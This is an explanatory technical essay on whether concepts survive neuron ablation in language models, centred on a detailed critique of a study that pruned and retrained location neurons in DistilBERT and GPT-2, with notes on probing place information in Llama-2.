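# Whether a concept survives the removal of its neurons or is replaced by another process in the model

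## What it means for a concept to survive ablation

Ablation means switching off part of a neural network to learn what that part does. Researchers who study language models (networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words) often use it to study a concept. They find the neurons that respond most strongly to place names, say, disable them, and test what the model can still do. The results are hard to interpret. For example, a model that labels the words of a sentence as persons, places, organisations and so on may still label "Damascus" a place after its location neurons are removed, or it may fail at first and succeed again after further training. In either case, the correct label doesn't show whether the old concept survived in a less conspicuous form or the model now produces the label by other means.

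In a real counterpart to this example, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, pruned the half of each model's neurons that responded most to location names and then retrained the models. In DistilBERT, a small model with 66 million parameters, the five tokens that most activated one neuron had included "1970" and "Bronze". After two epochs of retraining (two passes through the training data), they included "Damascus". Whether this is evidence that the model rebuilt the concept depends on what it takes for a model to have a concept.

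### Layers, neurons and directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) for each one. A stack of layers updates that vector. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, for instance from "Syria" to "Damascus", and a multilayer perceptron or MLP, which transforms the information at a single token. The layers add to the vector and do not overwrite it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the update as

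$$z^l = z^{l-1} + a^l + m^l$$

where $z^l$ is the vector after layer $l$, $a^l$ is the output of that layer's attention heads and $m^l$ the output of its MLP. This running sum is the residual stream. Whatever an early layer adds stays available to all the later ones, unless one of them adds something that cancels it, so a later layer can often get at the same information by more than one route.

Strictly, a neuron is a hidden unit of an MLP, which adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Some studies use the word for coordinates inside the attention heads or coordinates of a layer's output. The broader term "unit" covers any single coordinate of a model's internal activations, including all of these.

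A model need not represent a concept in a single unit. The concept may vary along a direction, which is a weighted combination of units, or along several directions that span a subspace. A representation is distributed if a pattern over many units carries the concept and no single unit is necessary. Researchers usually find directions by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label ("place" or "not a place") from the model's activations. If the probe is linear, its weights define a direction.

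A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour. A circuit for labelling places might consist of an early MLP that looks up the name, a head that checks the preposition before it, and a later layer that combines the two. Researchers use activation patching to test whether a component plays such a role. They run the model on "She flew to Damascus" and on "She wrote to Margaret", copy the component's activation from the second run into the first, and check whether the label changes.

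### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablating a unit means replacing its activation with another value, usually in one of three ways. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Resample ablation, a form of patching, sets it to its value on some other input.

The choice of replacement value strongly affects how much an ablation harms the model. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama disabled a random half of the attention neurons in the language model Mistral 7B. Its accuracy at predicting the next token fell from about 60% to 50% under mean ablation, 48% under zero ablation, and 26% when the neurons were given values taken from random strings of tokens. They explain that an ablation does damage in two ways: it removes the information the unit supplied, and it pushes the model's activations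 outside their normal range, which amounts to adding noise. This noise is unrelated to the concept under study, so a model that fails after an ablation may have lost less of the concept than the failure suggests.

Resampling can be less destructive than this. McGrath and colleagues drew their replacement values from 15 other prompts in the same dataset, which keeps the activations closer to ordinary ones. Pochinkov and colleagues found a minority of neurons whose activations do not centre on zero, so zero is not a neutral value for every unit. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) place all three methods on a single scale of how much of the original signal remains.

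Pruning is zero ablation applied to the model's weights. Lo and colleagues multiplied the weight matrix by a mask of zeros and ones, so the removal persisted across runs.

### When a state counts as a representation

Machine-learning researchers often call any internal activation a "representation". This usage makes it uninformative to ask whether a concept survives ablation, because an ablated model has activations too. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, makes a stricter notion from the philosophy of cognitive science testable by experiment. Harding counts a pattern of activations as representing a property if the pattern carries information about the property, the model uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property.

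Information is the easiest to check. Let $Z$ be the label ("place", "person" and so on) and $h$ the activations. The information that they share is

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

or the uncertainty about the label minus the uncertainty that remains once one knows the activations. A probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy, cannot fall below $H(Z \mid h)$. A probe with a low error on fresh examples therefore guarantees that the shared information is at least $H(Z)$ minus that error.

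Showing that a model uses information about a property requires an intervention. Harding's version changes the activations so that every plausible probe for the property becomes less certain, while probes for other properties keep giving roughly the same predictions. If the model's output then gets worse in the expected way, the model was using the information. For example, a model that has lost information about places should become less certain whether to label Damascus "place" or "organisation". If it starts labelling verbs as persons, the intervention has broken something else.

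Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, uses an example with two coordinates to show why the test must cover every plausible probe. Suppose a model stores a yes-or-no property $y$ twice, so that $h = (y, y)$, and a probe relies on the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe is now useless, but a new one can recover $y$ perfectly from the second coordinate. Whether the model's own performance suffers depends on which coordinate its later layers use. Something similar happens in practice. When Jiang deleted the direction that a probe had found in small sequence models and trained a new probe on what was left, the new probe matched the old one's accuracy in every case checked. An ablation can also disrupt a model's use of a concept without making the concept less readable. On a task that involves tracking how deeply brackets nest, the same deletion reduced a model's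 accuracy by close to a third, while the depth remained as readable as before.

Harding's last criterion, misrepresentation, applies, for example, when a model labels "Jordan" a country in a sentence about a basketball player. If a researcher shifts only the activations towards "person" and the model then labels the word correctly, the original activations had misrepresented it. Philosophers disagree about whether this criterion belongs in the definition of representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it because representation and misrepresentation alone explain neither success nor failure, and also objects to tying representation to a particular task. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. The dispute matters little for ablation experiments, because the experimenter chooses the task anyway, and being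 able to cause a predictable error by changing a state is good evidence that the model uses that state under either definition.

A concept neuron meets these criteria only in part. Lo and colleagues chose theirs by how far a neuron's average activation on location words differed from its average on other words. That difference is evidence that the neuron carries information about location, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information. The same is true of the neuron that came to respond to "Damascus".

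### Persistence, takeover, relearning and bypass

Suppose the model still labels places correctly, at once or eventually. There are four things that may have happened.

In *persistence*, parts of the model that carried and used the concept before the ablation continue to do so. For example, "place" might have been a pattern over several hundred units, of which the pruned neurons were only the most responsive. In that case, the layer that assigns labels used all of these units before the ablation, and the weaker signal from the remaining ones is still enough to assign the label.

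*Takeover* also needs no training, but it involves a component that mattered little before taking on the removed component's function. McGrath and colleagues disabled attention layer 18 of a seven-billion-parameter model on a factual prompt and found that attention layer 20 then contributed more to the model's preferred answer than it had in the intact model. Layer 20's input had changed, but its weights had not. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether such a layer replaces the missing features or just makes up for their effect on the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searches for such dormant backups by measuring how much each component matters in the intact model, measuring it again with the main components removed, and ranking the components by the increase. For location names, a backup might be a head that carries "Syria" over to "Damascus". It would be redundant while the model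 could look up the name directly, but would determine the label once that lookup was removed.

*Relearning* means that training after the ablation rebuilds the representation, in the same part of the model or elsewhere. Other neurons come to distinguish places from non-places, and the labels come to depend on those neurons.

In *bypass*, the model does the task without representing the concept. For example, it might label any capitalised word after "in" as a place. This rule gives the right answer for "in Damascus", a wrong one for "in Microsoft's view", and none for "Damascus rejected the offer". If most places in a test set followed "in", the test would barely distinguish this rule from a surviving concept.

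Bypass complicates the definition of representation, though. A state that registers "capitalised, after 'in'" carries information about places, the model uses it, and it can be wrong, so it would count as a representation of place if the criteria were applied loosely. The requirement to hold other properties fixed, together with test sentences where only the cue or only the concept is present, should exclude it. Harding allows that where two properties go together in the training data and no intervention can separate them, it may be indeterminate which of them the model represents. So there may sometimes be no boundary between a relearned concept and a very good bypass.

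Takeover, relearning and bypass all count as replacement, and any of them can occur alongside persistence. A retrained model might recognise "Paris" as a place using neurons that the pruning missed, "Nuremberg" using neurons recruited during retraining, and an unfamiliar village from the word "in". A single accuracy figure combines these cases without distinguishing them.

### Just after the ablation, and after retraining

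Researchers can test a model immediately after the ablation, with its weights frozen, or after retraining. Keeping these two tests separate clears up some of the confusion. Relearning can appear only in the second test, because only retraining changes the remaining weights. Persistence can appear in either test, and so can bypass, since the model may already have been sensitive to the word "in" or may pick up that cue during retraining. Takeover by definition happens without training, so the frozen model is the place to look for it, although the same backup may keep contributing after retraining.

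Lo and colleagues measured performance immediately after pruning and again after retraining. DistilBERT's F1 score, which combines false labels and missed ones into a number between 0 and 1, fell from 0.937 to 0.034 after pruning and recovered to 0.915 after two epochs of retraining. The score of DistilGPT2, a model of similar size, fell only from 0.434 to 0.385 after pruning. DistilGPT2 had not yet been retrained at that point, so relearning cannot explain the performance it kept.

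The concept may have survived the collapse in DistilBERT, rather than being lost and then rebuilt by training. The noise that an ablation adds can ruin performance by itself, and Jiang's bracket models lost accuracy while the relevant information remained intact. A little retraining might then only reconnect surviving information to layers that had stopped using it. The four terms do not fit that case neatly, because the information persisted but its use was relearned. This could explain any recovery that takes only a few epochs.

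### Same concept, at which level?

Two people can also disagree about whether a concept survived an experiment because "the same concept" can mean sameness at any of three levels. Harding borrows these levels from the vision scientist David Marr: what a system computes (which outputs go with which inputs), the algorithm it uses, and the physical or numerical implementation.

Each hidden unit of an MLP adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. If some of these units are pruned, other hidden units may, after retraining, add vectors that sum to the same direction, so later layers receive the same signal as before. If the pruned units are instead coordinates of the residual stream itself and stay at zero, any direction that involved them loses some of its components and cannot be fully restored. The model might still use the same algorithm of looking up the name, checking the context and assigning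 the label, but with the intermediate results along different directions. If the model bypasses the concept by relying on another cue, only the input–output behaviour is the same, and only on sentences where the cue works. A claim that a concept "came back" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the direction, the algorithm or only the behaviour returned.

Stroke researchers have long debated a similar question, since a patient who can lift a glass again may have regained the old movement or found a new one. Levin, Kleim and Wolf proposed definitions in 2009 to distinguish recovery from compensation. *Evaluating inter- and intra-rater reliability in assessing upper limb compensatory movements post-stroke* (Sauerzopf, Chavez Panduro and colleagues, 2024) summarises their definition of compensation at three levels: at the neuronal level, other brain regions take on the work of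 the damaged ones; at the level of body function, the patient moves in a different way; and at the level of activity, the patient uses a different limb. Caronni, Amadei and colleagues (2026), in *How deep is your recovery?*, note that one action can involve both recovery and compensation. A patient who reaches the glass by leaning forward, with the elbow barely extending, has recovered the movement of the hand and compensated for that of the arm. At the level of individual neurons, they count all improvement after a stable stroke as compensation, because the lost cells do not grow back. The same reasoning applies to a network whose pruned neurons stay at zero. If an experimenter lets the pruned weights train again, however, the old neurons themselves may return.

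## Location names pruned from DistilBERT and GPT-2, then retrained

Lo and colleagues first trained three small language models to tag names in news text: DistilBERT, which processes a whole sentence at once, and DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, which process it from left to right. After pruning and retraining, DistilBERT tagged names almost as well as before, and DistilGPT2 tagged them better. From changes in the neurons, the researchers concluded that the models had relearned the concept, mainly in earlier layers than before and in neurons that already responded to something similar.

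That may be what happened, but the pruning damaged much more than the location concept. Also, the measure used to track the concept would find location neurons in any model, even one with no information about places.

### Choosing the location neurons

The task, named entity recognition, is to mark the names in a text and sort them into persons, locations, organisations and a miscellaneous class. The English part of the dataset, CoNLL-2003, consists of Reuters news stories and has 14,987 training sentences with 7,140 locations. Lo and colleagues took each model, already pretrained on general text, and fine-tuned it on the tagged sentences for three epochs.

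To decide which neurons to prune, they used a second dataset, BERT ConceptNet, which labels single tokens with concepts such as "location". They recorded every neuron's activation on every token and, for each label $z$, averaged the activations over all words with that label. The result is a vector $q(z)$ with one entry per neuron. A neuron's score is its entry in

$$r(z) = \sum_{z' \neq z} |q(z) - q(z')|$$

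where the sum runs over all the other labels. They treat the problem as one of two classes, location and everything else, so the sum has a single term: the gap between a neuron's average on location words and its average on other words.

The formula takes the absolute value of the gap, so a neuron that averages 0.2 on locations and 0.9 elsewhere scores the same as one that averages 0.9 on locations and 0.2 elsewhere. It also ignores how much a neuron varies within each class. A neuron whose average moves from 5.0 to 5.7 but swings by several points from word to word scores the same as one whose average moves from 0.2 to 0.9 and otherwise hardly varies, although only the second would be much use for telling a place from another word. Ranking the neurons with a trained linear probe instead of this formula changed the paper's results by less than 1%.

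A "neuron" in the paper appears to be a coordinate of a layer's output, not a hidden unit of an MLP. DistilBERT and DistilGPT2 have six layers each, but the results cover layers 0 to 6, so layer 0 is presumably the set of token vectors that enters the first layer. Each of these seven vectors has 768 coordinates, for a total of 5,376. Numbering the coordinates from zero in blocks of 768 puts neuron 4148 in layer 5, which matches the paper. If the neurons were MLP hidden units, of which each layer has 3,072, the same numbering would put neuron 4148 in the second layer.

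The size of the GPT-2 model is also uncertain. The paper gives it 1.5 billion parameters but reports results for 13 layers, counting layer 0. That fits the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, better than the 1.5-billion-parameter version, which has 48.

Lo and colleagues divided the sorted list of neurons into groups of 100 and gave each group a saliency score according to its position, with 1.0 for the top 100 neurons. They then pruned the top half of the list, about 2,688 neurons in each of the two smaller models, by setting the neurons' weights to zero.

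### Tagging before and after retraining

Retraining used the same settings as the original fine-tuning and lasted up to eight epochs. The scores below are F1 scores, as in the earlier example. The overall scores after location or random pruning are averages over three runs, and all other scores come from single runs.

| Model and pruned neurons | Names scored | Before pruning | After pruning | 2 epochs | 8 epochs |
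|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, location neurons | all | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilBERT, location neurons | locations | 0.959 | 0.049 | 0.941 | 0.955 |
| DistilBERT, person neurons | all | 0.938 | 0.037 | 0.905 | 0.921 |
| DistilBERT, person neurons | persons | 0.965 | 0.020 | 0.947 | 0.949 |
| DistilGPT2, location neurons | all | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | all | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

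DistilBERT collapsed and came back to within a point or two of its old scores. DistilGPT2 was a poor tagger to begin with, which Lo and colleagues expected of a model that cannot read ahead. It lost little to the pruning and passed its original score within two epochs. They give no separate location score for DistilGPT2 and no F1 at all for GPT-2, so for these two models it isn't known whether the pruning affected the tagging of places in particular. (An appendix table for a single DistilGPT2 run seems to offer more detail, but its recall and F1 columns repeat those of a DistilBERT run digit for digit, apparently through a copying error.)

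The reported results don't show that the damage to DistilBERT was specific to locations. The paper describes the fall for location names as "even more pronounced" than the overall fall. This is true of recall, but F1 fell by 94.9% for locations and 96.4% for names in general. Pruning the person-name neurons had almost the same overall effect as pruning the location neurons. A direct test would be to score persons after pruning location neurons, and locations after pruning person neurons, but the paper doesn't report either. Some shared damage was inevitable, since two halves of the same 5,376 neurons have about half their members in common even if they are chosen independently.

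*Dissecting Language Models* (2024) describes a more selective way to prune. It scores each unit by its importance on a "forget" dataset relative to its importance on a "retain" dataset, so a unit that matters for both can stay. For location names, the retain dataset could consist of sentences that mention only people and organisations. Ranking by $r(z)$ doesn't account for a neuron's importance to other classes, so a neuron that responds to capital letters, or to names of any kind, can rank high for locations and be pruned, which removes it for every other class too.

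The pruned DistilBERT's other scores indicate what kind of mistakes it made, although the paper doesn't work this out. The model found 14.7% of the names, and 1.9% of its labels were correct. The English test set has 5,648 names in 46,435 tokens, so these rates imply about 830 correct labels out of some 44,000, or nearly one predicted name for every word. The validation set gives much the same ratio. Only around 3,000 of the labels can have been locations. The model therefore attached name labels almost everywhere, mostly of the wrong kind, rather than tagging persons and organisations normally while missing places.

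Losing inputs to the classifier that assigns the labels could produce such errors by itself. The classifier takes the last layer's 768 outputs as input, and going by the paper's layer percentages, the pruning removed nearly 600 of these in DistilBERT. The classifier had learned its weights with all 768 present, so it would probably have failed with most of them missing, even if the rest of the model still carried information about places. The collapse is therefore weak evidence that the concept was gone.

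In DistilGPT2, removing a random half of the neurons cut F1 by about 51%, from 0.443 to 0.219, whereas removing the location half cut it by 11%. Recovery was also slower after random pruning. Lo and colleagues say that this "aligns with expectations", because random neurons probably don't capture coherent concepts that the task needs. But if the location neurons were critical and the random ones weren't, removing the location neurons should have done more damage. The comparison suggests that in this model the neurons selected by the ranking were less important to the tagger than average. There is no random-pruning result for DistilBERT, where pruning had a dramatic effect and the comparison would have been most useful.

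### Saliency is a rank

The main evidence for relearning is where the salient neurons were before pruning and after retraining. In DistilBERT, layer 6 had the largest share of neurons with saliency above 0.5 before pruning, at 22.1%. After retraining it had 9.0%, and layer 4 had the largest share, at 20.1%. In DistilGPT2, the share in layer 6 fell from 25.8% to 7.8%, and layer 5 then had the largest share, at 20.7%. Lo and colleagues infer that the concept moved from later layers to earlier ones.

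However, saliency only measures a neuron's rank. If retraining restored just a hundredth of the original difference between location words and other words, evenly across the neurons, their order and every saliency score would be the same as before pruning. Even in a model with random weights, neurons' averages on location words and other words differ slightly, so sorting them would still give the top 100 a saliency of 1.0 and about half of all neurons a score above 0.5. Saliency can therefore be used to compare neurons within one model, but it can't show whether the concept is absent, weaker or stronger than before.

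The number of salient neurons hardly changed because the definition fixes it, and the published percentages support this. The calculations in the rest of this section use those percentages but do not appear in the paper. Lo and colleagues describe each figure as the percentage of a layer's unpruned neurons that are salient. However, the figures for all layers add up to 100%, so they must show how the salient neurons are divided among the layers. For DistilGPT2, every figure corresponds to a whole number of neurons if the total is 2,600 before pruning and 2,700 after retraining. For example, 25.846% of 2,600 is 672, and 7.778% of 2,700 is 210. These totals are 26 and 27 groups of 100, and both are close to half of 5,376. GPT-2's figures fit a total of 4,600 both before and after.

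A ranking can also make a concept seem to move between layers when nothing has been relearned. Most of the neurons pruned from DistilBERT were in the later layers, because most of the high-ranking neurons were there. If the pruned neurons stayed silent afterward, the top neurons in the new ranking must come from the survivors, relatively few of which are in the last layer. The right-hand column below shows what the shares would be if every surviving neuron were equally likely to count as salient.

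| DistilBERT layer | Before pruning | After retraining | Expected from survivors alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3% | 9.0% | 16.3% |
| 1 | 11.4% | 13.5% | 17.2% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 16.3% | 18.2% |
| 3 | 11.4% | 16.3% | 17.2% |
| 4 | 13.5% | 20.1% | 15.1% |
| 5 | 19.0% | 16.0% | 9.6% |
| 6 | 22.1% | 9.0% | 6.5% |

Pruning alone could explain the fall in layer 6 from 22.1% to 9.0%, since it would reduce the share to about 6.5%. Layers 4 and 5 have more salient neurons than pruning alone would produce, and layers 0 and 1 have fewer. These differences could be a trace of relearning, but they could equally reflect the tendency of this model's later layers to rank higher, which existed before pruning and would persist among the remaining neurons.

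The same effect can raise the average saliency of a layer. A neuron ranked 3,000th in the intact model, for example, has a saliency of about 0.45. Setting 2,688 of the neurons above it to zero moves them to the bottom of the list and raises this neuron to 312th, with a saliency of about 0.94, even though its own activations have not changed. Saliency among the surviving neurons should therefore rise even if the model learned nothing about places.

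### Pruned neurons that became salient again

Both explanations assume that the pruned neurons stayed inactive, but the paper is ambiguous about whether they did. Lo and colleagues write that the concept moved to the "remaining" neurons, and one of their diagrams for person names marks the pruned neurons in the retrained DistilBERT as inactive. But in the abstract they describe tracking the concept in the pruned neurons during retraining, and their pseudocode compares pruned neurons with their original state. They link to a library for scoring the tags and to the BERT ConceptNet dataset with its scripts, but not to code of their own that would show whether the pruned neurons stayed inactive.

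The averages for person names in DistilBERT are most consistent with the pruned neurons being silent after retraining. Mean saliency was then 0.759, 0.797, 0.797 and 0.872 in layers 3 to 6. If the averages included all 5,376 ranked neurons, the overall mean would be about 0.5, so the other three layers would have to average around 0.09. It seems more likely that the pruned neurons filled the bottom half of the ranking and were left out of the averages, which would by itself give the remaining neurons an average of about 0.75.

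In DistilGPT2, by contrast, some of the neurons that were salient after retraining had supposedly been pruned. Before pruning, 672 of the 768 neurons in its last layer were salient. All 672 were in the top half, which Lo and colleagues pruned, so at most 96 neurons in that layer survived. After retraining, 210 neurons in the layer were salient, so at least 114 of them must have been neurons that the pruning had supposedly removed. Repeating this subtraction for each layer gives a minimum of 665 such neurons across the whole model, about a quarter of the 2,700 salient neurons. For GPT-2, if it is the smallest version, the minimum is 515 out of 4,600.

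Layer 0 also shows that the pruned neurons did not stay at zero. It had 26 salient neurons before the pruning, so at least 650 of its 768 neurons must have survived, yet only one was salient after retraining. If the pruned neurons had stayed at zero, the survivors would have outranked them and filled much of the new top half. The results for random pruning agree. Pruning half of DistilGPT2's neurons at random should leave about 384 in each layer, but 736 of the 768 in the last layer were salient after retraining.

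These counts assume that both columns of percentages come from the same run, or from runs with similar rankings, which the paper doesn't confirm. One table may also have its columns swapped. Before pruning, DistilGPT2's salient neurons should be spread across the layers in much the same way whether location neurons or random ones are pruned next, but the last layer has 25.8% of them in one table and 7.0% in the other. Swapping the columns of either table would remove most of the conflict.

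The error is more likely to be in the table for location pruning. In the intact GPT-2, only 0.8% of the salient neurons were in the last layer, so a low figure seems normal for models of this family. A swap would also help explain why random pruning did more damage. Location pruning would then have removed about 200 of the last layer's outputs, which the classifier uses, compared with about 384 for random pruning. The minimum number of neurons that became salient again would hardly change (about 100 in the last layer and 650 overall), because it depends on the sum of the two columns. But the salient neurons in DistilGPT2 would have shifted towards the last layer instead of away from it.

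GPT-2's published figures already show such a shift. The last layer's share of salient neurons rose from 0.8% to 11.2% after pruning and retraining, the largest share of any layer. Lo and colleagues describe GPT-2's outcome as a roughly even spread. That is fair for the other layers, but the outcome is hard to reconcile with a general move to earlier layers. The low starting figure may be an artefact. In the intact model, the shares climb steadily to 11.4% in layer 11 and then drop to 0.8% in layer 12. GPT-2 rescales its vectors after the last layer, and since $r(z)$ uses raw activations, shrinking all the values in a layer would lower its neurons' ranking without removing any information.

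If pruned neurons did become salient again, the obvious explanation is that their weights, which were free to change during retraining, grew back. That would be relearning in the same neurons, not the move to new neurons that the paper describes. Some of the "pruned" neurons may instead have carried information about locations throughout. A coordinate of a layer's output belongs to the residual stream, so it contains whatever earlier layers added to it, and setting one layer's weights for that coordinate to zero removes only that layer's contribution. Deciding between the two explanations would require the activations of the pruned neurons before any retraining, which the paper doesn't report.

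### What the individual neurons responded to

The words that activated individual neurons are better evidence of a change. Lo and colleagues compared the five tokens that accounted for most of the variation in a neuron's activation across stages of training. One of the five most salient neurons after two epochs of retraining, neuron 4983, had responded most to surnames in the original model: "Wilcox", "Clintons", "Navarro", "Peterson" and "Wallis". After retraining, its top tokens were "Straits", "Town", "Congo", "Delhi" and "Hague". Another, neuron 4976, had top tokens that included "Workers" and "Regenerative" before retraining and "Buckinghamshire" and "Manitoba" afterward.

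A shift in ranking alone could not produce this, since the neurons now respond to different words. Retraining made some neurons more responsive to places, but the model may already have had that information, and the tagger may not use these neurons. The result isn't evidence that the concept moved to earlier layers because, judging by their numbers, four of the five neurons are in the last layer and the fifth is in the one before.

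Neuron 4148, the paper's main example, is a less clear case. Its original top five tokens were "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". "Damascus" appeared in the top five after two epochs, along with "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Venezuelan", but was gone after four. "Nuremberg" appeared after four epochs and was gone after eight. The final top five were "Maltese", "Malaysian", "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Nordic". None of these is a place name. Most are words for nationality or origin, which CoNLL-2003 tags as miscellaneous rather than as locations. BERT ConceptNet also has a separate label for origin.

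Lo and colleagues think this neuron blends old and new concepts, an example of polysemanticity (one neuron responding to several unrelated things). "Bronze" and "Egyptian" had been on the original list. But that list was already a mixture, so the blend isn't new, and the neuron seems to have gained nationality more than location. They don't say whether they pruned neuron 4148.

Their own check of the saliency score gives mixed results. They looked at the top tokens of six neurons with different scores, expecting more place names as the score rose. The neuron with a saliency of 0.810 had "Lithuanian", "Australian" and "Malaysian" in its top five. The neuron with the maximum score, 1.000, had "Outback", "Burger", "Fords", "Alignment" and "Universe". They conclude that the highest scores clearly go with locations, but that is hard to see in the second list. A neuron's average response can differ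 between two classes of words even if its strongest responses are to words in neither class, so top tokens and saliency may measure different things.

To test whether the neurons that took on the concept had been "primed" for it, the researchers compared each neuron's top five tokens before pruning and after retraining. They turned the tokens into vectors with Word2Vec, a standard method that places words with similar uses close together, then averaged the five vectors at each stage and computed the cosine of the angle between the two averages. A value near 1 means the neuron's top words are close in meaning at the two stages, and the researchers treated anything above 0.5 as a meaningful relation. In DistilBERT, many neurons scored above 0.5 on both saliency and similarity, and the researchers took this as a sign that location had moved into neurons that already responded to something related.

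This evidence is weak. The paper doesn't report how similar two unrelated neurons are, so it is unclear how unusual a value above 0.5 is. If the surviving neurons rise into the top half of the ranking automatically, many will have high saliency whatever they responded to before, and the ones that changed least will have the highest similarity. A cluster of neurons with high values on both measures could then consist largely of neurons that hardly changed.

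The results for person names further weaken the case for priming. When Lo and colleagues pruned person neurons from DistilBERT, average similarity after eight epochs was 0.925 in layer 0 and fell with every layer, to 0.107 in layer 5 and 0.043 in layer 6. Layers 5 and 6 also had the highest average saliency, so where person names were most prominent, the neurons' top words bore almost no resemblance to their earlier ones. Some neurons might still have been primed, and the paper's plot for person names does show a group with both high saliency and high similarity, but priming can't have been typical of the layers with the highest average saliency.

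In a further experiment, Lo and colleagues pruned the half of DistilBERT's neurons most salient for three narrower concepts (origin in the United States, Mexico and Canada), then checked whether the broader concept of North American origin came back. They report a limited recovery, with average saliency between 0.45 and 0.65 in most layers. But 0.5 is the average of any complete ranking, so a layer near that value is only average. Saliency fell sharply in layer 6 and rose in layer 5, much as with location names, and the same explanation about surviving neurons could apply.

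Lo and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They describe the relation between saliency and similarity as unclear, point to the wide spread of both scores (standard deviations of about 0.2), and claim only that pruned concepts "tend to" move to neurons that captured similar ones. They add that models of other sizes and designs may recover differently, and that their check of saliency against individual neurons would not scale to many neurons. In the preprint's abstract, they wrote that the findings demonstrate that models can blend old and new concepts in single neurons, but in the conference version's abstract they write only that the findings suggest this.

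### What retraining could have taught

Retraining used the same labelled names as the original fine-tuning. Each epoch of the English data contains 7,140 tagged locations, so by the first measurement, after two epochs, DistilBERT had trained on more than 14,000 of them over roughly 3,700 weight updates. The original fine-tuning had taken a model that had never tagged a name to an F1 of 0.937 in three epochs, so reaching 0.915 after two isn't obviously fast. It would suggest that something had survived the pruning if the pruned model recovered the concept faster than an equally damaged model without it could learn it, but Lo and colleagues trained no such comparison model. They also report no scores between zero and two epochs, so recovery could have taken most of that time or only the first few hundred updates.

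The retrained models had also trained for longer than the base models they were compared with. After eight epochs of retraining, a model had trained on the task for eleven epochs, whereas the base model had trained for three. The extra training alone may explain DistilGPT2's rise from 0.434 to 0.507, and even the randomly pruned version ended slightly above its starting point. An unpruned DistilGPT2 with eight extra epochs might have scored higher than 0.507. If so, the pruned model had not fully recovered, even though it had passed its old score.

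The scores also don't show which cues the retrained models rely on. Reuters stories often open with a dateline, a city name in capitals followed by a date, and a rule for that pattern would tag many locations correctly without information about the city. The test sentences come from the same source as the training sentences, so such a rule would work equally well on both. The tokens that came to activate neuron 4983 make it unlikely that retraining bypassed the location concept completely. But a model can have neurons that respond to "Delhi" and still do much of its tagging by position and format, and the experiment includes no sentences that separate these cues from the location names themselves.

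Just after pruning and before retraining, DistilGPT2 kept 89% of its overall F1. Persistence, takeover or bypass could each explain this. Without a separate score for locations, we also can't rule out that the model lost the ability to identify them but kept it for the other classes.

In DistilBERT, Lo and colleagues pruned the neurons with the largest gaps between location words and other words, but the remaining 2,688 still had smaller gaps. A pattern across many small gaps can distinguish two classes as reliably as a few large gaps, and studies of intact models have found information about places in such patterns. So retraining may only have reconnected surviving information to the classifier. Lo and colleagues didn't train a probe on the pruned model before retraining it, which would have measured how much information was left.

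## Where place and entity information sits in an intact model

The amount of a concept that pruning removes depends on how widely the concept was spread across the model. Researchers have studied this spread in intact models by training probes to read facts about names from the activations. They have also deleted the information a linear probe can find and checked whether the model gets worse at its own task.

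Most of the work on places concerns coordinates, whereas Lo and colleagues studied the simpler concept of being a place. A model could represent that Damascus is a place without representing where it is. But coordinates are easy to score, and the problems with reading and removing them also apply to the simpler concept.

### Reading coordinates from Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places through Meta's Llama-2 models, which have 7 to 70 billion parameters. They saved the residual stream at the last token of each name and fitted a linear regression, or probe, to predict latitude and longitude from that vector. On names not used in the fitting, the probe reached an R² of 0.881 for the smallest model and 0.911 for the largest. (R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, where 1 is perfect and 0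 is no better than always guessing the average.) For places within New York City, it reached only 0.219 to 0.359. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. A nonlinear probe did only slightly better on places worldwide, which suggests that the information lies along directions in the residual stream.

A linear probe can do well here even if the model has no map, because the probe can supply the geography itself. If the model has one direction for "in France", another for "in Japan", and so on, the regression can weight each by the country's latitude and put every town at the centre of its country. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the training data. They measured the error for each place as the fraction of other places that the probe put closer to its true location than the place itself. For the largest model, leaving out the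 country raised this error from 0.071 to 0.164, where chance is 0.5. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has geographical features of its own.

They then searched for single neurons whose input or output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. These neurons are hidden units of an MLP. One of them is number 7,573 in its layer, so it can't be a coordinate of that model's residual stream, which has only 4,096. The activations of these "space neurons" tracked the true locations of both cities and natural landmarks.

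Gurnee and Tegmark treat the probe and the neurons as rough bounds on what the model represents. The probe gives an approximate upper bound because it learned from the true coordinates and may combine information that the model never combines. A single neuron gives a lower bound because the model learned whatever that neuron tracks from next-token prediction alone. Gurnee and Tegmark expect the full representation to be spread across many neurons. If so, deleting the best space neuron removes the part that is easiest to find and leaves most of the rest.

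In an appendix, they set such neurons to zero, one at a time, in the 7-billion-parameter model while it processed Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they listed the ten contexts where the model's prediction of the next token worsened most. For one space neuron, seven of the ten came just before a climate code, such as "Aw" for tropical savanna. The largest increase in loss was 2.1, which makes the correct code about eight times less probable if the loss is in natural-log units, as is usual. For another neuron, the list included sentences about Mount Etna, Mount Elbrus and Tenerife in which the next word was "Europe".

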